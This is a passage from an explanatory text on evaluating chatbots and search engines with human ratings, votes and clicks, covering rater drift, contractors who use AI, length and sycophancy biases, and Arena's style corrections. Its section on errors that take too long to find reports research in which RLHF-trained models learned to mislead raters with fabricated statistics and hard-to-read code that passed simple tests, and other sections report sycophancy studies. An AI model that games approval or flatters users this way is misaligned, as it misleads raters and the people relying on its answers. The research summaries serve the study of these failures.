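The team should also find out why the anchor score fell. If half the raters are new, for example, the continuing raters may still average 3.60 on the anchor set while the new ones average 3.20. In that case, the fall comes from turnover, and more training for the new raters may fix it.

The correction fails if drift affects the two sets differently. Suppose the anchor answers are short because an old version of the chatbot wrote them, and raters have come to expect more detail. They might mark the anchor answers down by 0.20 but the longer fresh answers by only 0.05. The real change would then be −0.07 + 0.05, or −0.02, and the team would have mistaken a slight decline for an improvement.

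If raters become stricter about medical warnings, an anchor set with no medical questions may not show the change. Facts can also change, so raters need the date of each anchor answer. The anchor set also won't correct for a change in the mix of requests between January and June.

The anchor set should therefore cover the same subjects, lengths and levels of quality as current answers. If anchor scores fall by 0.5 on medical questions and 0.1 on everything else, the team needs a separate correction for each group. It also has to replace anchors gradually, with raters scoring the old and new ones together at least once. Bing has had to build harder gold sets over time because better labellers were getting almost everything right on the old ones.

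Sampling error is a further problem, since the corrected change combines the errors in four averages. The previous section's example had a variance of 0.6 between requests and 1.2 between raters. With those figures and independent ratings, the corrected change of +0.13 would have the following 95% intervals:

| Fresh ratings each time | Anchor ratings each time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.20 to +0.46 |
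| 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.02 to +0.28 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | +0.02 to +0.24 |

The anchor answers are the same both times, so the variance between requests cancels out, but the raters' random errors don't. With 100 anchor ratings, the team can't tell whether the chatbot improved, or even whether the raters drifted. Only the largest of these samples would be large enough to show an improvement. The intervals would be even wider if a few people gave all the ratings.

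If the team only wants to know whether June's chatbot is better than January's, it can run both on the same requests in June and have raters score all the answers in one batch. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the margin of error would be at most about 0.12, compared with 0.15 for an anchor set of the same size, and the team would not have to assume anything about drift since January. But it would have to keep the old version running, and the comparison would reflect the raters' standard in June. The anchor set is still useful for following scores over several years, because adding up the gains from a long series of separate comparisons also adds up their errors.

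### Raters who use AI

These controls can detect honest raters who change their standard, but some raters don't make the judgement themselves. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI because they wanted "a little boost" and found no joy in the job. This contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

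Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to review ChatGPT's output. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar, or to use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. Instead of using detectors, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and must not explain their suspicions to the contractor, who could then hide the signs more easily.

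This method probably misses many cases and may also lead reviewers to accuse honest people. Some people naturally write in a repetitive style, and a contractor who edits a chatbot's text can remove the signs. Wording provides clues only if the task includes writing, as Project Lily's does. When a rater just selects a score, reviewers have little evidence except how long it took. Reviewers also can't tell how many people they missed from the number they caught.

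In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. The estimate is not a good guide to how many professional raters use AI today, because it covers a single writing task on an open marketplace and chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

A rater who uses a capable chatbot may pass every ordinary gold item. If several raters ask the same chatbot, their agreement will probably rise too, and the team might credit its training when it is actually paying people for a model's judgement. A sudden rise in kappa together with much shorter working times is a reason to investigate. The team could also mix in some gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people usually get right. A rater who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answer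 would stand out, but the team would have to update these items as the chatbots improve.

### Random answers and sabotage

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

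Suppose honest raters comparing two systems prefer the new one 70% of the time. If 10% of raters choose at random, the new system's overall share falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%, or 68%. If the same 10% always pick the answer they consider worse, they choose the new system only 30% of the time, and its overall share falls to 66%. Raters who deliberately choose the worse answer therefore lower the share by twice as much as random raters, though neither group changes the winner in this example.

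The damage could be much greater on a subject that only a few people rate. If one of three raters on medical questions always picks the worse answer, a majority vote is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake. But consistent sabotage is easy to detect with gold comparisons. On 20 pairs with an obvious winner, a random rater would get about 10 right, while a saboteur would get almost none. A saboteur who only occasionally picks the worse answer would be much harder to find.

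### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Raters can also make mistakes because they have too little time or knowledge for the job. In 2023, six of Google's contract workers told Bloomberg that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as the company competed with OpenAI. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes Bloomberg's finding that workers without specific expertise had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Internal documents contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes per answer. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some of these workers earned as little as $14 an hour.

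Liu, Zhang and Liang's raters needed about four minutes per answer, so a rater with three minutes for a long medical answer would probably have to skip some checks. Gold items on easy subjects wouldn't reveal the skipped checks, and neither would an anchor set if the raters had always rushed.

Disputes over working conditions can also lead to turnover. In September 2025, GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini chatbot, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about differences in pay, according to AFP. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) quotes Google's reply that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Whoever employs the raters, Google would still have to check whether those who remained and any replacements applied the same standard.

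The workers' accounts don't show how many errors the deadlines caused. A team could find out by randomly giving some raters three minutes per answer and others six, then comparing their accuracy on the same gold items. If the longer limit raises accuracy on medical answers from 70% to 85% but makes no difference on recipes, the team can pay for the extra time on medical answers only. If accuracy on medical answers stays at 70% even with six minutes, the raters probably lack the necessary knowledge, and the team should send those answers to a pharmacist or doctor.

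## Errors that most raters share

Gold items and repeated ratings can expose raters who rush, guess or change their standard. These checks are much less likely to catch a mistake that careful raters also make, such as giving a long answer too much credit because it looks thorough.

Suppose raters score a chatbot's long answers 0.3 points too high on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the average of 100 independent ratings is √(0.3² + 1²/100), or 0.32, and with 10,000 ratings it is still 0.30. The extra ratings shrink the 95% interval from ±0.20 to ±0.02, which makes the team more confident in a score that is still about 0.3 points too high.

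Agreement statistics don't reveal shared errors either. If every rater picks the longer of two answers, they agree perfectly. To measure a shared error, a team has to vary the suspected cause, for example by showing raters a long and a short version of the same advice. Much of the evidence below comes instead from ordinary votes, where the longer answers may also be better.

### Length and formatting

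The data company Scale AI runs a chat application that sometimes shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers 13 models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

Users also favoured answers with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text, without headings or bold type. When Scale AI corrected for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. French voters seem to have similar tastes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a government-backed site for comparing chatbots. Of the features it measured, bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most consistently associated with winning.

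Waiting time is harder to interpret. Scale's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. They may have seen the delay as a sign of careful thought, but slow models also often reason more before they answer, so some of their answers may have been better. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site, suggests the opposite preference is possible, because fast answers may seem more fluent and reliable.

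*Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a more direct test of formatting. Two people compared formatted answers with plain prose in 30 pairs and chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts (63% for one person and 50% for the other). With so few verdicts, the true figure could be from about 44% to 70%, so the test can't confirm a preference for formatting or rule it out.

### Confident tone

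In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowd workers missed some factual errors in every group of answers, but missed more in the assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers admit that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

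Other raters' overall scores for the answers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because a good answer may also deserve a confident tone. But the overall scores were a poor guide to accuracy. In a related experiment, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

Hosking and colleagues also included some answers to the wrong request, to check that raters were paying attention. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although a statement doesn't become false by being off topic. A rater who dislikes an answer may therefore mark it down on every question. Separate questions about accuracy, tone and usefulness are still worth asking, but the ratings won't be fully independent.

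### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people favoured sycophantic answers in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its models. A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of people's preferences. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

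In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages that each stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. These workers had not written the messages, so they had no opinion of their own to defend. They also had no internet access, and some probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

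Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right.

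The exceptions matter more. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own messages. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data contains enough cases where the user is wrong. But the collections differ in their users, questions and instructions, and the comparison can't show which of these caused the different gaps.

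Better preference data may not remove sycophancy from a chatbot. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before they learned from any comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues traced more of the behaviour to earlier stages, when the models learned from ordinary text and example answers. Raters' bias can still do harm, because teams also use ratings to choose which version to release.

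### Errors that take too long to find

A chatbot can also learn to make mistakes that raters don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a computer program. The researchers rewarded the models with scores that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge the output.

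For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Raters who made more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
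| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the second reward, raters were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than random guessing. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

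The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because it included fabricated economic statistics. The models' programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests. Many faulty programs passed those tests but failed on harder cases.

The programming result partly reflects the researchers' choice of reward. In a pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A developer with thorough tests shouldn't expect the same outcome. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters much less often. The models were also far weaker than today's, so these percentages aren't estimates for current chatbots. They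 do show that rising approval doesn't prove rising accuracy, even when raters work hard.

### Public votes and the Bradley-Terry model

The best-known human ratings of chatbots come from volunteers on Arena, a site first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the original site worked. A visitor typed a request and saw answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then voted for one, called a tie or marked both as bad, and learned the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a model because of its reputation, but the length and tone of an answer can still sway them.

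A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model a strength β, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models. Rearranged, the formula for the probability *p* that model A beats model B is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β_A − β_B

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. Each difference in strength is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, so A should be 0.81 stronger than C and beat it in 69% of votes, even if voters have never compared the two directly. This prediction could fail if voters preferred A to B for its style but C to A for its accuracy. Arena converts the strengths to points, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%.

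### Correcting votes for style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to this formula. For length alone, the new version is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β_A − β_B + γ*z*

where *z* is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the sum makes *z* large for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small for answers of 500 and 520. The computer estimates γ together with all the strengths, using every vote. Li and colleagues also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, but length had by far the largest effect.

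Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes. A's answers are 600 tokens long, B's are 300, and γ is 0.9. Then *z* is 300 / 900, or one third, and length accounts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 of the log-odds. The rest is

0.405 − 0.30 = 0.105

which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. This is the formula's estimate of how often A would win if both answers were the same length. Fewer than 100 votes are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from a tie, but for 53% it takes about 1,400. In practice it would take more, since γ is itself an estimate.

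The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, below most of the leading ones and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. A year later, Scale AI's correction for length, formatting and loading time dropped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Arena has kept finding new biases to correct. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

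### When length is a merit

An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so Arena can safely remove the effect of position. Removing the effect of length is less safe, because a longer answer may be better. If one of two replies about ibuprofen is longer because it warns people on warfarin, voters are right to prefer it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where an answer that explains each step is both longer and better. Arena later extended the correction to positive tone and warned that tone might also be related to quality.

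In the example above, suppose half of the effect of length came from useful content. The correction should then remove only 0.15 of the log-odds, which would leave a win rate of about 56%. The votes can't show whether the true share is half, all or none, so a team should report the result with and without the correction. If A wins both ways, the share doesn't affect the decision. If the winner changes, the team needs an experiment in which editors shorten A's answers without removing anything useful.

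Scale's correction for loading time may remove some of the credit a model deserves for quality. It moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh, but Scale also found that such versions did better than ordinary ones on difficult requests. If the extra reasoning makes answers both slower and better, correcting for slowness penalises the model for its better answers.

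The right correction also depends on the product. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it did not correct its search ranking for style while it studied the difference.

### The dispute over private testing

Correcting for style, even perfectly, would not correct for developers choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

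To test the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also ran simulations, but their paper gives two different results: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena replied that these simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said new votes would soon remove it. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test several versions, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

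Arena is right that an advantage gained by luck fades. Each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with that margin, the luckiest would score about 21 points too high on average, which corresponds to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%. With more votes, the advantage would be smaller, as in Arena's estimate. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until it had collected enough new votes.

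A developer who privately tests 27 versions of a model will find the one that voters like best. If the versions really differ, new voters will probably like it too, so new votes don't remove the developer's advantage. Arena calls this a good thing because it helps developers find their best models, but that is true only if voters prefer the best answers. If they also reward length or flattery, private testing helps a developer find the version that benefits most from those preferences.

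Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this test has only 500 questions and uses a model judge instead of human voters. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer could improve its public ranking this way, but teams have good reason to check any gain on requests of a different kind.

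### Helping raters to find the errors

A style correction adjusts votes that people have already cast, so it can't reveal a factual error that nobody noticed. Raters also need better conditions for checking facts. The evidence that the usual remedies work is weaker than the evidence that the biases exist.

More time may help raters, especially those who use every minute they have, but it doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' question task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people can do this work well if they aren't rushed. The second reward in that study also came from people with no time limit, yet the model trained on it still misled the later raters. Tools don't guarantee success either. The students could run the programs, but they still accepted almost half of the faulty ones after the model was trained,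 because they tried only simple cases. A team could give raters a list of difficult cases to test.

Experts need less time to spot errors in their own field. A pharmacist already knows that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, so they are more likely to notice when a confident answer leaves out the warning. Hosking and colleagues expect that knowledgeable raters with precise instructions and several examples would be less prone to these biases, though they didn't test this. General experience in a field may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' students were experienced programmers. The team should test its experts on known errors of the kind it wants them to find.

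Claim-by-claim checking directs raters to the facts, but tone may still influence them, as it did when Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers a separate question about factual errors. A team could copy each claim into a plain sentence and show it to raters without the rest of the answer. The false claim "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin if taken with food" is easier to judge when it doesn't follow three friendly, accurate sentences. This should reduce the effect of tone and formatting, but someone still has to read the whole answer to check for omissions.

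A model can help raters by splitting a task into parts, writing tests for a program, criticising an answer, or debating another model while a person judges. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. An AI assistant flags 80 of these, but also 90 of the 900 sound answers. Raters who trust every flag will catch 80 errors and wrongly reject 90 good answers. They can clear most of the false alarms by checking each flag against a reliable source, which means checking only 170 answers. The 20 unflagged errors are more worrying, because raters who rely on the assistant may stop looking for them. If the assistant is the same model that wrote the answers, it may also have the same gaps in its knowledge. A chatbot that doesn't connect ibuprofen with warfarin will leave out the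 warning and then fail to flag the omission.

A team can measure both effects before it adopts an assistant. It can randomly assign raters to review answers with known errors, including some that sound convincing, with or without the assistant's help. It should then count the errors each group catches and the good answers each group rejects. For the group with help, it should also count the errors raters miss when the assistant raises no flag.

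## The gap between ratings and what users need

Even an expert rater with plenty of time can misjudge an answer, because someone else asked the question. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with back pain that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin if she takes it with food. A team could measure the effect of that reply in four ways.

| What the team measures | A possible result |
|---|---|
| A rater's score | Low if the rater looks up the interaction, high if not |
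| What the user says | Thumbs-up, because the reply was clear and reassuring |
| What the user does | She ends the conversation and comes back next week with another question |
| Whether the reply helped her | Her back hurts less, but she is at risk of serious bleeding |

Teams mostly collect the first three measures, because the last depends on events outside the product. They then have to assume that a high score, a thumbs-up or a return visit means the product helped the user. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on search engines.

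### What Google's raters miss

At the antitrust trial, Oard quoted internal Google documents that list several weaknesses in the company's ratings. In 2018, Google's staff noted that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular anything is. In 2021, they added that raters sometimes undervalue recent results because they pay too little attention to freshness or don't know what was happening when the person searched.

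Technical queries are hard to rate because a page can look relevant without solving the problem. If a programmer searches for an error message, a page that repeats the message in its title may look better than one that explains the fix. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) describes an earlier study by Kinney and colleagues that compared general raters with experts on programming and biomedical queries. The general raters seemed to rely too much on how prominently a page displayed the query's words.

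What users want from a query can depend on when they type it. People who search for "nice pictures" normally want attractive images, but on the day of an attack in the French city of Nice, most wanted news and photographs from there. A rater who saw the query a month later would probably choose the attractive images. According to Oard's slides, Google handles such cases with a system called Instant Glue, which collects clicks and other behaviour from the past 24 hours with a delay of about ten minutes.

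Older clicks would not have helped. Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that old pages tend to have more clicks than new ones because they have had longer to collect them, and that Google has to compensate for this. Rare queries are also a problem because they have few clicks or none.

Google's staff also doubted that any single number could cover everything that makes a search engine good. *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 presentation, lists 18 aspects of search quality, including privacy and variety of topics, with the comment "Capturing everything in a metric is tough!" In 2021, staff were still reminding each other that the IS score only approximates how useful results are to people.

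### Asking the person who searched

Chouldechova and Mease tested how much accuracy raters lose when they judge other people's queries. They asked paid raters in the United States to contribute searches from their own Google histories, and collected 23,530. Each rater then compared pairs of result lists for their own queries and for some of the other raters' queries, without being told which were which. In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list in each pair worse so they could count how often raters chose the better one.

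In one of these experiments, the researchers made the worse list by deleting the third word of the query. For "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the worse list came from a search without "Mastercard". The people who had made the searches preferred the better list so consistently that 24 of their judgements would have been enough to establish a difference, compared with 43 from other raters. When the researchers instead swapped two higher results with two lower ones, it would have taken 191 judgements from the searchers or 322 from other raters. In two other experiments, the searchers had no significant advantage.

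Part of their advantage may have come from memory. In three of the experiments, the better list was Google's own top ten, which the searchers had probably seen before. But they also did significantly better when most results in both lists came from far down the ranking. In that case, the figures were 19 and 24.

The sixth experiment tested a real change Google was considering. Ordinary raters had judged it fairly negatively, while results from live traffic were much more neutral. The people who had made the searches were neutral too, which suggests the ordinary raters were wrong about what users wanted. Chouldechova and Mease did not reveal what the change was, so nobody outside Google can check this interpretation.

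A team can't easily replace its raters with people who judge their own searches. It can't trace the people behind its search logs, and volunteers choose which searches to share. One set of volunteered queries contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google's US queries, so a search engine that handled misspellings badly would have looked better than it was.

### Whether better scores help people

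People can prefer one list of results over another without getting more done with it. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) tested whether a better ranking formula had a practical benefit. They chose a formula that had scored 81% higher than a basic one on earlier topics, and had 12 librarians and 12 graduate students use both through the same interface. The searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

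Searchers found 39% of the known answers with the better formula and 33% with the basic one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and all of it came from the question about Cuban sugar.

The better formula may still have helped people. On the six topics in the experiment, its score was only 17.6% higher than the basic formula's, and people found about 18% more answers with it, but the experiment was too small to establish a benefit. The results for single topics are stronger evidence of a gap between scores and how well people did. On a question about falling birth rates, the better formula's score was more than four times as high, yet people did no better with it. On two other topics its score was lower, but people did at least as well.

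The searchers' own opinions did not reliably predict their success either. Those who felt confident that they had found everything tended to find more, but those who said they knew the topic well found less. Satisfaction with the results was not a significant predictor.

*User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) used simpler tasks and result lists of controlled quality. With better lists, people were no faster at finding one relevant page and found only slightly more relevant pages in five minutes.

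The way they scored the lists helps to explain this. They used average precision, which Scholer (2012) describes as the mean of the precision scores at each relevant result. Precision at a given position is the share of results down to that point that are relevant. Suppose there are four relevant pages. List A has them in positions 1, 5, 6 and 7, and list B has them in positions 2, 3, 4 and 5:

A = (1/1 + 2/5 + 3/6 + 4/7) / 4 ≈ 0.62

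B = (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 ≈ 0.68

B has the higher score and is better for someone who wants all four pages, but A is better for someone who needs only one, because A lists that page first. Google's position weights would also favour B, by 56 to 53, if each relevant page scored 100 and each irrelevant one 0. *A comparison of evaluation measures given how users perform on search tasks* found two distinct categories of measures, those that focus on the top of the list and those that summarise more of it. A team should choose between them based on what its users are trying to do.

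People also make up for a poor system. Turpin and Hersh re-examined the earlier results in 2001 and concluded that searchers had probably managed by finding useful documents further down the list. In 2008, Smith and Kantor had 36 people search with either a standard system or a deliberately worsened one. Both groups were equally successful, but those with the worse system had to change how they searched. A team that measures only whether people succeed will miss this extra effort.

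### Whether better scores satisfy people

Studies of satisfaction have found a closer connection with ratings, though its strength depends on the formula used to turn ratings into a score. In 2007, Al-Maskari and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with Google's results. Satisfaction correlated strongly with precision and with cumulative gain, which adds up the value of the results. It had almost no correlation with a normalised version that divides the total by the best score possible for that query. If the only available page is mediocre, a search engine that puts it first gets a perfect normalised score, even though the page may not satisfy the person searching.

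In *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, Mao and colleagues (2016) compared outside raters' relevance labels with searchers' own reports of how useful each page was. The searchers' reports predicted satisfaction better than the raters' labels did. A page can be relevant to the query but useless to someone who has just read the same facts elsewhere.

Outside raters could also judge usefulness when Mao and colleagues told them more about the search. This is another reason to give raters the person's earlier queries or messages.

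The findings of these studies conflict less than they seem to. Satisfaction can rise because a task feels easier, even if people complete no more of it. Tasks also differ in whether they need one good page or many, and some experiments were too small to detect a moderate benefit. However, none of the studies supports the assumption that a 10% higher score means 10% more help.

Chatbot users may also find it harder than search users to work around a bad answer. Someone who sees ten links can skip a poor one, but a false sentence in a fluent reply looks much like the true sentences around it.

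### What a click means

A search engine can avoid the raters' guesswork by observing its users, who far outnumber the raters. *Unified Click Prediction* (Lehman, 2023), a set of slides that Lehman, a Google engineer, presented in 2016, put the number of new examples of user behaviour at about a billion a day. Lehman thought that showing people what they want to click was close to Google's goal but not the same, because pursuing clicks alone would promote clickbait and appealing but irrelevant pages, and demote official ones. He compared pursuing clicks alone to memorising material instead of understanding it.

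Google's logs also don't record whether a result was good. In Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a presentation from 2020, an employee explained that people had worked on this problem for more than 15 years. They start with a small set of results whose quality they already know, often from ratings, and look at how users behave with the good and bad ones. For example, if someone clicks on three results, all three were probably bad, because a good one would have ended the search.

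With this method, how engineers interpret clicks depends partly on ratings. If raters wrongly label confusing medical pages as good, engineers may learn to read confused users' behaviour as a sign of success.

Clicks also depend on position, since people are more likely to notice the results at the top. Suppose 90% of people look at the first result and 27% click it, while 30% look at the fourth and 15% click it. The first gets nearly twice as many clicks, but only 30% of the people who look at it click it (27/90), compared with 50% for the fourth (15/30). To estimate how much position matters, a team can swap results at random for a small share of users and compare the clicks.

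Dwell time, the time someone spends on a page after clicking, helps separate useful pages from clickbait. Researchers often treat a visit of at least 30 seconds as a good sign. According to Search Engine Land, a Google slide from 2016 listed "position weighted long clicks" as the measure used in its live experiments. But someone who wants a phone number may find it in five seconds, and someone reading a badly written page on drug interactions may stay for three minutes without finding the answer.

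Many successful searches end with no click because the answer was on the results page. Someone who reads the weather forecast and leaves produces the same record as someone who gives up. The team can check whether the person soon repeats the search, which would suggest that the results failed. But the woman on warfarin would not search again if an AI Overview had wrongly reassured her.

Clicks are most reliable for comparing two rankings of the same kind. In interleaving, the mixed-list test that Google used for Navboost, the same person chooses between both systems' results under the same conditions, so differences between users matter less. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, found that for very small differences between systems, interleaving on about 50,000 searches was as reliable as scores based on judgements for 5,000 queries.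 Searches from ordinary users cost much less than judgements, so a popular search engine can afford the larger number.

In *Ranking for Research*, Google's own staff called the link between users' behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous" and warned that individual examples are hard to interpret.

### How worse results raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

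To see why the number of queries misled the team, it helps to split it into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a visit in which someone tries to get something done. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month and make two queries in each, for a total of 20,000. If worse results force them to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If they later become frustrated and have only nine sessions a month, it falls to 19,800, but a short experiment would record only the earlier increase.

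Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as a better measure of success, because a good search engine should need fewer queries for each task but give people reasons to return. Even this measure depends on people noticing bad results, since someone who trusts a false answer has no reason to leave.

### Feedback on a chatbot's answers

According to an internal Google presentation, when users click one of ten links, they implicitly show which result they think is best. A chatbot usually gives only one reply, so users have no other reply to compare it with, and developers have to look for less direct signs of what users prefer.

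| Signal | It may mean that the answer was bad | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user found a mistake | The user disliked a correct refusal or an unwelcome fact |
| Regenerated answer | The first reply was unusable | The user wants several ideas for a birthday poem |
| Rephrased question | The chatbot misunderstood | The user has realised that they asked the wrong question |
| No return visit | The user lost trust | The user solved the problem |

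Developers learn more from a regenerated answer if they can tell which version the user kept. If someone asks for a second version of an email, the version they copy is probably the one that suited them better, but their choice doesn't show whether the email contains a false date.

Rephrased questions and corrections, which Liu, Zhang and Choi found to be common, are useful mainly for finding faults. A team can read a sample of these messages to learn what went wrong, but simply counting them is risky. A chatbot that asks whether the woman takes any other medicines makes the conversation longer but safer.

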